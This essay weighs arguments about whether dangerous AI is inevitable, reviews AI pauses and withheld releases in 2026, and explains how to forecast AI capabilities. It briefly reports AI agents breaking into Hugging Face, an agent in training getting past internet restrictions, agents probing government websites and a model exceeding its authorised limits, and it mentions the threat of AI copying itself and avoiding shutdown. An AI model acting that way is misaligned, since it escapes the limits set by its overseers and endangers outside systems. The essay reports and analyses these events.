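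One commenter on LessWrong, a discussion site where many people who work on AI safety write, argued that human cloning could produce millions of people like John von Neumann, which would be an immense advantage. Mechanize has the stronger argument here, since clones would take twenty years to grow up and might not share his interests. But the commenter also noted that delaying superintelligence by a generation might be very useful. Mechanize treats a delay of one generation as too short to matter, but it would be a great success for people who want time to make AI safe.

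### Creating a substitute

Drago also argues that people can change which technologies have substitutes. For a long time nothing could compete with coal and oil on price, but governments subsidised solar and wind power, which now can. He wants companies to do something similar with AI by developing systems that help people work instead of replacing them, and he expects heavy demand for them from workers who want to stay employed.

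This is a good answer to Mechanize's account of nuclear power, because it shows that policy can produce a substitute. The comparison is weaker for jobs. A solar panel produces the same electricity as a coal plant, but an AI assistant that needs a person would have to compete with a system that doesn't. If replacing the person were cheaper, governments might have to subsidise the assistant forever. Drago sees part of the problem. He wants developers to start before people lose their incomes and can no longer pay for tools.

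Even if AI were successfully built to assist workers instead of replacing them, the danger would remain. An assistant could leave everyone in their jobs and still help someone break into a power company's network, so protecting jobs is a separate aim from keeping dangerous capabilities out of the world.

Drago's other source of leverage is the shortage of talented researchers. By his account, Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars, was turned down, and reportedly had to add another half a billion. If so few people can advance the field, they could slow it by refusing to work on it. But a company can usually hire somebody else when one researcher refuses, and researchers will have less leverage if AI systems take over more of the research.

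Mechanize's essay ends with an advertisement for software engineers. This is consistent with the founders' belief in inevitability, because they say that people can bring the outcome forward, though Drago thinks people who really believed in inevitability would not need to recruit. The founders' financial interest is still relevant. *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* (Eisikovits, 2024) notes that AI companies profit from the technology's adoption and so gain when everyone thinks it inevitable. That is a reason to check the founders' arguments carefully, but it doesn't make the arguments wrong. One LessWrong commenter thought the founders had held similar views well before they started the company.

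### Whether humanity can learn to refuse

Garrison Lovely, whose 2026 book *Obsolete* criticises the attempt to replace human labour, at first doubted that anyone could stop it. According to a review of the book in Jacobin, *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), Lovely treats human obsolescence as a problem of political economy. In *Help me launch Obsolete*, a post announcing the book, Lovely (2026) admits that the unprecedented money going into AI is the best reason to think both that the project will succeed and that it is inevitable. He changed his mind while studying the Nuclear Freeze, a 1980s American movement that called on both superpowers to stop testing and building nuclear weapons. He credits the movement with making President Reagan reverse course on arms control, and concludes that stopping the project is "ambitious, but eminently achievable".

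The number of nuclear warheads in the world fell from around 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000 today. Public pressure was only one cause, since Reagan also found a Soviet leader who wanted cuts. Both countries kept enough warheads to destroy each other. The Freeze is still a closer model for AI than cloning is. AI companies already have powerful systems, as the superpowers already had warheads, so the proposal is to stop making stronger ones. Satellites let each superpower count the other's missile silos, and they can photograph data centres, but they can't detect improvements in software.

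Jan Kulveit, who researches the risks of AI, makes a more general objection on LessWrong that Mechanize ignores how humanity's ability to act together could change. People are not well coordinated now, but he thinks they are coming to act more deliberately, and that a civilisation that acted deliberately could choose among technologies. He describes a race between people who build tools for coordination and people who build AI that makes human labour worthless.

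Some evidence supports his trend. Most countries now accept nuclear inspections, which would have been hard to imagine in 1940. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force 25 years after the first bomb, and AI companies release new models every few months, so coordination could grow and still come too late.

A commenter on Kulveit's post offered silk as another case of successful control. China kept the method of making it from spreading westward for centuries, despite the huge profits available to anyone who learned it. But China made and sold silk itself, so the example shows that a valuable secret can last a long time, not that anyone will forgo a valuable technology.

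### Timing and details

Another reply to Mechanize is that small events can greatly change the course of history. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. He may have prevented a nuclear war. His decision shows how much can depend on one person, but it concerned the use of a weapon his country had built long before.

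In the LessWrong post *Human agency at stake*, Senyakk replies to a colleague who had stressed such contingencies, arguing that they mostly affect timing. Cornelius Drebbel built a steerable submarine in 1620, but nobody used one in combat for almost two centuries. Senyakk accepts that automation is inevitable but argues that its distribution is not, because societies can still decide where to use it, how fast, and who benefits. That distinction is sensible for unemployment, but less reassuring for a capability whose first use could be catastrophic, because its distribution would then hardly matter.

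Keller partly defends determinism in *Water Above the Ocean*, on the grounds that how people produce things strongly shapes how they live. Growing rice, for example, requires a large group to share irrigation, while a single family can run a wheat farm. On this view, a government that no longer needs its citizens' work has less reason to treat them well, so Keller does not share Mechanize's optimism.

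But Keller also turns the founders' metaphor against them, pointing out that much of the world's water is in lakes and glaciers high above the sea, and that some ice has stayed frozen for over a million years. Britain was probably going to lose its empire anyway, but Canada became independent gradually, while in India the process displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. Similarly, how advanced AI is developed could matter even if its development were inevitable. Keller does not want the United States to stop alone, and takes into account the lives that would be lost because of a delay.

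Barnett, one of Mechanize's founders, gave his own reasons in the discussion of Kulveit's post. He believes faster AI could save billions of lives through medical breakthroughs, thinks a violent takeover by AI is unlikely, and doubts that a pause would make one less likely. Whether he is right about a pause doesn't depend on whether AI is inevitable. A pause would only delay the cures if he is right, but even one that everyone knows is temporary could be worthwhile if it gave researchers time to find safeguards that work.

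### How AI compares with earlier technologies

Scoring AI on the factors from the historical comparison gives a mixed result.

| Factor | AI in October 2026 | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| Known route | Partly: more computing power and data keep improving models | Arrival |
| Useful products on the way | Many, with customers for every generation | Arrival |
| Able actors | A few companies in front, many close behind | Control now, arrival later |
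| Cost | Very high in front, falling for any given ability | Control now, arrival later |
| Substitutes | Narrower tools for some uses, none for all of them | Mostly arrival |
| Ease of hiding | Hard for the largest data centres, easy for copied software | Mixed |
| Law or norm against it | Voluntary promises and a few laws | Arrival |

Products matter more for AI than for any of the ten earlier technologies, because the income from one model helps to pay for the next. In *Import AI 458*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues that some future progress is "already locked in" because companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars in computing facilities (Clark, 2026). He probably exaggerates a little, since owners could use the same chips to run existing models, and the nuclear bomber was cancelled despite the billion dollars already spent on it. But the bomber had no paying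 customers, and a company that already owns the chips needs less new money for its next training run.

The route to dangerous AI is less certain than the spending suggests. A recent essay on OpenAI's website states a "strong expectation" that progress could continue at its present speed into recursive self-improvement, where AI systems improve their successors. That expectation rests on internal results, which outsiders can't check.

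AI is also hard to ban because the same abilities make it useful and dangerous. A model that finds weaknesses in software can help an engineer repair them or a criminal exploit them. Von Neumann's complaint that useful and harmful techniques cannot be separated applies more fully to AI than to mirror bacteria.

Hardware offers the best opportunity for control, because only a few companies can make the most advanced chips and training the strongest models takes huge numbers of them. Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity*, puts Colossus 2 first at about 946 megawatts, nearly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Nobody can hide a data center that size from a government looking for it. In his essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre calls inevitability "a choice masquerading as fate" and proposes hard global limits that would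 hold AI's general capability to about the human level. He thinks this would take less international cooperation than people assume.

Limits on hardware would probably work best at first. Suppose that training a model with some dangerous ability costs $1 billion today and that the cost halves every year. After ten years it would cost about $1 million, which thousands of organisations could pay. Enriching uranium, by contrast, still takes a specialised plant that inspectors can look for. Limits on AI hardware would have to keep tightening, or defences would have to improve before the ability became cheap.

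Companies can also give their models away. In September 2026 Xiaomi released a model that anyone can download. One version scored 46.3 on an index of general ability, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*. Claude Opus 5.5, the leading model, scored 58. So followers are still some way behind, but nobody can recall a model once people have copied it.

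### Pauses and withheld models in 2026

In 2026, AI companies paused some work and withheld some releases. Lasting restraint would go further and leave a system unbuilt for years. Companies that pause intend to resume the work, and a withheld system already exists even if no one can buy it. The conditions under which companies took these steps make lasting restraint look difficult.

In February Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is strong evidence for the view that dangerous AI will inevitably be built, since Anthropic presents itself as unusually concerned about safety and had made the promise voluntarily.

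Even without the pledge, companies paused some of their work that summer. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI halted for two weeks the training that prepared its latest models for release. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic announced on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. These pauses were short, however, and followed incidents that threatened the companies themselves. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, sixteen days after it announced its pause.

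OpenAI paused again later that month, more broadly. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* attributed the pause to an agent in training that got past internet restrictions on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead connected the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

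OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. Giving up a release hurts a company that competes for customers, but customers may not want a model that ignores its limits. A company can also still use a model it withholds. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a different model that it has not released.

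Some executives wanted the whole industry to slow down. Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step, the only one it could take alone. Altman agreed and promised to match it, according to the news agency ANI, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security.

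Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, while OpenAI's broader pause was only days old. Neither launch contradicts the essay, which called for a slower pace rather than a halt, and Google restricted access at first. But they show that a company that pauses alone risks losing customers to a rival. If that happens, other companies will be less willing to pause next time.

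Only governments could remove that problem, by binding every company at once, and US President Donald Trump has refused to do so. He said in September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and promised never to "stifle" AI. On 29 September he and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and unenforceable in court. Days later he put Jay Clayton, his intelligence director, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force".

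China and the United States have begun to talk about AI. On 25 September, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the American government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. The talks do not limit what either country builds, but they matter because the two governments have authority over most of the leading developers. An agreement between them to limit development could therefore stop many developers at once. Each government would need a way to check that the other was complying, and a reason to think the limit would make it safer.

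The companies' pauses do not yet show that the companies would accept such a limit. OpenAI still aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and it can pause to improve safeguards without giving up that goal. It would be stronger evidence of restraint if a company knew how to build a more dangerous model and expected to profit from it, but did not build it for years while its rivals went ahead.

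## What the record means for forecasts of dangerous AI capabilities

OpenAI plans to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The genie argument includes no such date, but governments and companies need one, because they would prepare very differently for a capability two years away than for one two centuries away.

### Putting a date on "eventually"

To turn "it will come eventually" into a forecast, somebody has to name the capability, choose a deadline and estimate three probabilities:

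1. *F* is the chance that the capability will be feasible early enough for somebody to achieve it by the deadline.
2. *P* is the chance that an able actor will pursue it, assuming that it is feasible in time.
3. *U* is the chance that nothing blocks the work, assuming that it is feasible and that somebody pursues it. A law, a treaty, a war or bad management could all block it.

The chance that the capability arrives by the deadline is *F* × *P* × *U*. With illustrative values of 0.7, 0.95 and 0.9, the chance is about 60%.

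| Assumption | *F* | *P* | *U* | Chance of arrival by the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 60% |
| Probably not feasible in time | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 34% |
| Almost certainly feasible in time | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 81% |
| Few able actors want it | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 38% |
| Even chance that something blocks it | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 33% |
| Somebody will certainly pursue it and nothing can block it | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 70% |

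If the genie argument is entirely right about human behaviour, as the last row assumes, the forecast rises by only ten points. Changing the estimate of feasibility moves it from 34% to 81%. Herbert Simon correctly predicted that people would keep pursuing machine intelligence but misjudged when it would be feasible. Fewer than half of the innovations that Kahn and Wiener listed as "very likely" arrived within 33 years, which is another reason not to set *F* too high. The dispute about inevitability matters more to people who want to prevent a technology, because *P* and *U* can fall much further than they can rise in this example.

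Each estimate has to assume that the earlier conditions have been met. A forecaster who forgets this will usually set *P* too low, because investors who ignore a hopeless project may pay for a promising one. The same mistake can make *U* too high, because governments are more likely to ban a frightening technology that works than one that doesn't.

For AI, *P* should also include capabilities that companies produce by accident. Few customers want a model that can copy itself across the internet, but a company might create one while trying to build a model that is better at programming. A forecaster who considered only the demand for self-copying models would miss this possibility.

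A single figure such as 60% also doesn't show how little anyone knows about the factors multiplied to produce it. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mainly from ignorance rather than randomness. Its example is a die that has a star on one side and might have stars on three others. The chance of rolling a star is then somewhere between one in six and four in six. Similarly, if *F* could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9, *P* from 0.8 to 0.99 and *U* from 0.5 to 0.95, the forecast could be anywhere from 16% to 85%. A range this wide is frustrating for a planner, but it reflects what is known more accurately than 60% does.

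### Forty years without an arrival

Somebody who makes a dated forecast should also decide in advance what to conclude if nothing happens. Suppose a forecaster is 80% sure that a technology is coming and thinks that, if so, it has a 5% chance of arriving each year. The remaining 20% is the chance that it will never come. If it is coming, the chance of forty years without it is 0.95^40, or about 13%. If it is not coming, forty empty years are certain. The forecaster's belief that it is coming should therefore fall to

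(0.8 × 0.129) / (0.8 × 0.129 + 0.2) ≈ 34%.

The forecast for the next twenty years also falls. The forecaster initially gave the technology a 51% chance of arriving within twenty years. After forty years without it, the chance for the next twenty is about 22%. Someone who began 99% sure that the technology was coming would still be about 93% sure, so a long wait does little to change a confident believer's mind.

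The result depends heavily on how soon the forecaster expected success. If the forecaster expected a 2% chance of success each year, forty years without success would reduce the 80% belief only to 64%. With a 10% yearly chance, the same forty years would reduce it to about 6%. A forecaster who predicted a technology soon should therefore lose more confidence than one who always thought it would take centuries.

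This rule would have worked badly for AI. Someone who started with 80% and 5% when the Dartmouth researchers proposed their project, and then only counted the years, would now give human-level AI only about a 10% chance of arriving. The rule wrongly treats every year as an equally good opportunity. Computers in 1960 were far too weak to run a modern neural network, so the failure to build human-level AI that year was almost no evidence about whether anyone could build it later.

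Measured rapid progress can outweigh decades in which a technology fails to arrive. In the first example, the odds that the technology is coming start at 4 to 1, or 80%, and fall to about 0.51 to 1 after forty years. Suppose researchers then measure rapid progress that is ten times as likely if the technology is coming as if it is not. The odds rise to about 5.1 to 1, or 84%. One measurement can outweigh forty years because each year without the technology is weak evidence. At a 5% yearly chance, most years would pass without it even if it were coming.

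AI has many such measurements, including the steep rise in METR's time horizons. People waiting for molecular assemblers had nothing comparable to watch.

But a measurement justifies a factor of ten only if it tracks the capability in question and will not soon level off. Levelling off is hard to predict. Fisher and Severini describe how Theodore Modis, a critic of Kurzweil's forecasts, fitted an S-shaped curve to internet adoption in 2005 and expected it to settle at about 72%. Adoption in the United States is now around 92%. Modis offered the figure only as a rough illustration, but it shows that people can predict a plateau too early as well as miss one.

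People can also agree on the measurements but disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* points out that someone can expect rapid gains on benchmarks but a long wait for human-level AI, because they doubt that benchmarks reveal much about it. It considers this a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, a forecaster who expects such AI fairly soon, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is decades away. Erdil is also one of the Mechanize founders who wrote that humanity cannot choose its technologies, so someone can firmly believe that a technology is inevitable and still expect it to take decades.

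### What good forecasters expected in 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) brought together 169 people in 2022 to forecast threats from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The institute wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade one another. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts among the participants. Superforecasters are people with a measured record of accurate forecasts, mostly about politics and economics over short periods.

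The participants worked in teams for four months. They wrote down their reasons and could win prizes for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so for distant dates they gave higher scores to participants who correctly predicted what other experts and superforecasters would answer. This gave participants a reason to think carefully, but it may also have rewarded them for knowing what their peers believed.

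One question was when a single "advanced AI" system would meet four conditions. It had to answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems like those in job interviews, learn the old Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from no more than about 100 hours of play, and pass a two-hour conversation test in which judges tried to expose it as a machine. The superforecasters' median date was 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120. The nine AI experts who answered had a median of 2046.

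The 2060 date should not be quoted as a forecast of AGI, because in a survey after the tournament the superforecasters gave a median chance of only 13% that AGI would arrive by 2070. The survey defined AGI as AI that could cheaply replace all human labour, or that changed the economy as profoundly as that would. The superforecasters also gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but only a 3% chance that it would do so by 2100. These answers cannot both be right, because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. The survey did not reward accuracy, so people may have answered carelessly, but the answers show how much a date can depend on the wording of the question.

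By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute found that both groups had badly underestimated progress in AI.

| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
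| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results were not independent, because the same rapid improvement in language models lay behind them all. If they had been, all four together would have been about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters', but the experts' real advantage was much smaller. Still, the superforecasters gave olympiad gold a 2.3% chance by the date it happened, so they were clearly expecting slower progress in mathematics. That is some reason to think that their date of 2060 is also too late.

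Both groups made the opposite mistake about green technology, expecting too much progress. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured only a small fraction of what either group had predicted. The participants were therefore not simply pessimistic about technology. The experts had a better record on AI, but the two groups were almost equally accurate over all the resolved questions.

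Individual forecasters also failed to beat the simple methods of assuming no change and extending the current trend, partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events. The result still supports using measured trends, at least for forecasts of two or three years.

The institute had hoped to use short-term scores to judge whose long-term views to trust, but the correlations between accuracy on the resolved questions and estimates of danger by 2100 were all close to zero. A review published by Open Philanthropy found no overall bias in an earlier tournament about AI progress on the forecasting site Metaculus, so it is not safe to assume that forecasters always underestimate AI. The next large set of questions is due to resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and AI experts 9%.

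### Whether the dispute is really about timing

Since the tournament had not brought the two sides together, the institute tried again with a smaller group. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports on this study of 22 people in April and May 2023. Eleven were sceptical about the danger from AI, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were experts worried about it. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and others in the effective altruism movement recommended them. The organisers chose people who disagreed, so the gap between the groups does not show how divided experts are in general.

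The participants read, argued online and held video calls for eight weeks. At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation could not recover. The median concerned participant gave 25%. By the end the figures were 0.12% and 20%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the remaining gap.

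Both sides largely accepted that the technology would arrive. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human mental performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. Their estimates of the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years were also fairly similar, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group.

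This makes the argument look like one about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Postponing advanced AI by ten years makes little difference if severe harm is centuries away, but it would increase the time to prepare by half if harm might come in twenty years.

But timing is only part of the dispute. The thousand-year question covered more kinds of harm than extinction, including a large fall in population and very low well-being, so some of the apparent agreement may come from the broader definition. A fairer test would fix the date when AI arrives and ask about one outcome, which is roughly what the survey after the 2022 tournament did. Hadshar reports that when forecasters assumed AGI by 2070, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction from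 AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. Even under this shared assumption, the experts' median was six times as high.

The remaining disagreement is about what happens after powerful AI exists. The two sides in the 2023 study disagreed about how soon powerful AI would far surpass people in every relevant field and how often it would develop dangerous goals. They also disagreed about whether killing everyone would remain difficult and how well society would respond. Some sceptics thought that powerful AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, or that many uncommon tasks would still require people. The genie argument is about whether a capability will exist, so it is irrelevant to most of these disagreements.

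The sceptics also distrusted arguments with many steps. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate is one such argument. He gave a 65% chance that AI systems able to plan and act strategically would be feasible by 2070, and an 80% chance that people would have strong incentives to build them. He then gave a 40% chance that safe versions would be much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones, and a 65% chance that some of the systems would seek power in a highly damaging way. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps hold. Multiplied together they give about 14%, so an error in any of them would change the result.

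Multiplying the probabilities of many steps does not always favour the sceptics, however. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that when the sceptics summarised the concerned group's position, they left out its first point, that avoiding extinction "requires many things to go right". The result depends on whether the steps are needed to cause a catastrophe or to prevent one, and which of these is true of AI cannot be settled by arithmetic. If five independent conditions, each with an 80% chance, must all hold for a catastrophe, its chance is about 33%, but if all five must hold to prevent one, its chance is about 67%.

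Evidence might still narrow the gap. The participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the danger. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself independently and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics had found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but said they would respond to demonstrations. But the organisers expected the answer to one of the best questions to close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap. The break-in at Hugging Face does not settle the question about dangerous abilities, because it did not show whether AI can sustain itself and resist being switched off.

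### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

The AI Futures Project, a group best known for its AI 2027 scenario, announced in August 2026 that its forecast dates assume AI development goes as fast as technically feasible. Its earlier documents had implied that the dates allowed for political delays, but the forecasters had not thought much about this, and some had assumed the opposite. They decided that a forecast without deliberate delays would be more informative than a guess about how likely various delays were.

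One milestone they forecast is an Automated Coder, the point at which the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Their simplest method starts from how much AI speeds up coding. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimates that coding is now twice as fast as it would be without AI, a gain of 100%. He thinks this gain doubles every five months and that an Automated Coder would correspond to coding 20 times as fast, a gain of 1,900%. Growing from 100% to 1,900% takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a forecast of spring 2028.

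That date depends heavily on the starting point. Kokotajlo thinks 1.04 times is roughly the lowest plausible speed today. The extra 0.04 would have to double almost nine times to reach 19, which would take until about spring 2030. The higher estimates rely partly on surveys of Anthropic's employees, who the authors think probably overestimate how much AI helps them.

The authors also extrapolated METR's time horizons and AI company revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates. They find this encouraging. The agreement is less persuasive because they chose the inputs themselves, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views. Another author, Brendan Halstead, thought the model too confident and lowered its probabilities to 60% for an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

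The project calculated these figures on the assumption that there would be no deliberate delays, which removes one of the main reasons for *U* to be below 1 in the three-part calculation. An ordinary forecast has to account for possible delays. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a serious slowdown, which would reduce the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 60% to 20%. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20%, or 48%. OpenAI announced pauses in some of its training within weeks of the update, so the project's assumption was already not quite true.

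The assumption is useful to a government deciding whether to intervene, because the government needs to know what might happen if it does nothing. Investors and students choosing a career need to know what will probably happen, so the assumption is less useful to them.

### When people act on the forecast

A forecast of AI can also change whether anyone builds it. Fisher and Severini argue that believing AGI is inevitable makes companies and governments want to build it first. They write that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe it was.

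This would happen if developers preferred a joint halt to a race but feared being left behind. Suppose two companies each value a joint halt at 3, building alone at 2, a race at 1 and halting alone at 0. Each should build if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to build. If both put the chance at 60%, both will build, and if both put it at 40%, both will halt. Either way, each will think it judged its rival correctly. The technology and the companies' preferences are the same in both cases, so their expectations determine whether the technology gets built.

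Anthropic's conduct in February 2026 fits this fairly well, since it dropped its promise to pause in cases where it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In an older example, the Americans spent heavily on the Manhattan Project to beat a German programme that had already been cut back. But if a company would rather build while others halt than join them, perhaps for the profits, it will build regardless of what it expects its rivals to do. Persuading it that the technology isn't inevitable would then achieve little, and governments would have to change its incentives.

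Belief also has less influence over whether a capability is feasible. It can bring in money and researchers, which may make the capability feasible sooner, but it cannot guarantee that anyone will find a missing idea. The rival national programmes of the 1980s brought money to AI but did not produce general intelligence. Fisher and Severini's argument is strongest when developers already have a promising method and are deciding how fast to pursue it, as they are now.

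Forecasts can also help prevent what they describe, as Kennedy hoped his warning about 25 nuclear powers would. The AI Futures Project has published proposals for pacing American AI development, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. If governments adopted such proposals and an Automated Coder arrived long after 2030, the delay would not show the project's forecast was wrong, because the forecast applied only if nobody slowed down.
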